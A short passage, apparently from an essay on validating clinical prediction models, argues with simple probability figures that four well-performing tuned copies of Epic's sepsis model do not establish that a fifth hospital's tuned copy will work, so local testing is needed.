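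These theorems are not much of an obstacle for a hospital that buys a finished model and leaves it unchanged. The hospital can test the model on its own patients, although the result applies to later patients only if they resemble the ones tested. The theorems matter more for the second version of Epic's sepsis model, because each hospital tunes its own copy. Wong and colleagues tested four tuned copies, and all of them ranked patients well. But if tuning produced a poor copy at one hospital in five, four hospitals chosen at random would all get good copies 41% of the time. Four successes rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 53%. A fifth hospital should therefore test its own copy before using it, and test it again whenever it retrains the model.
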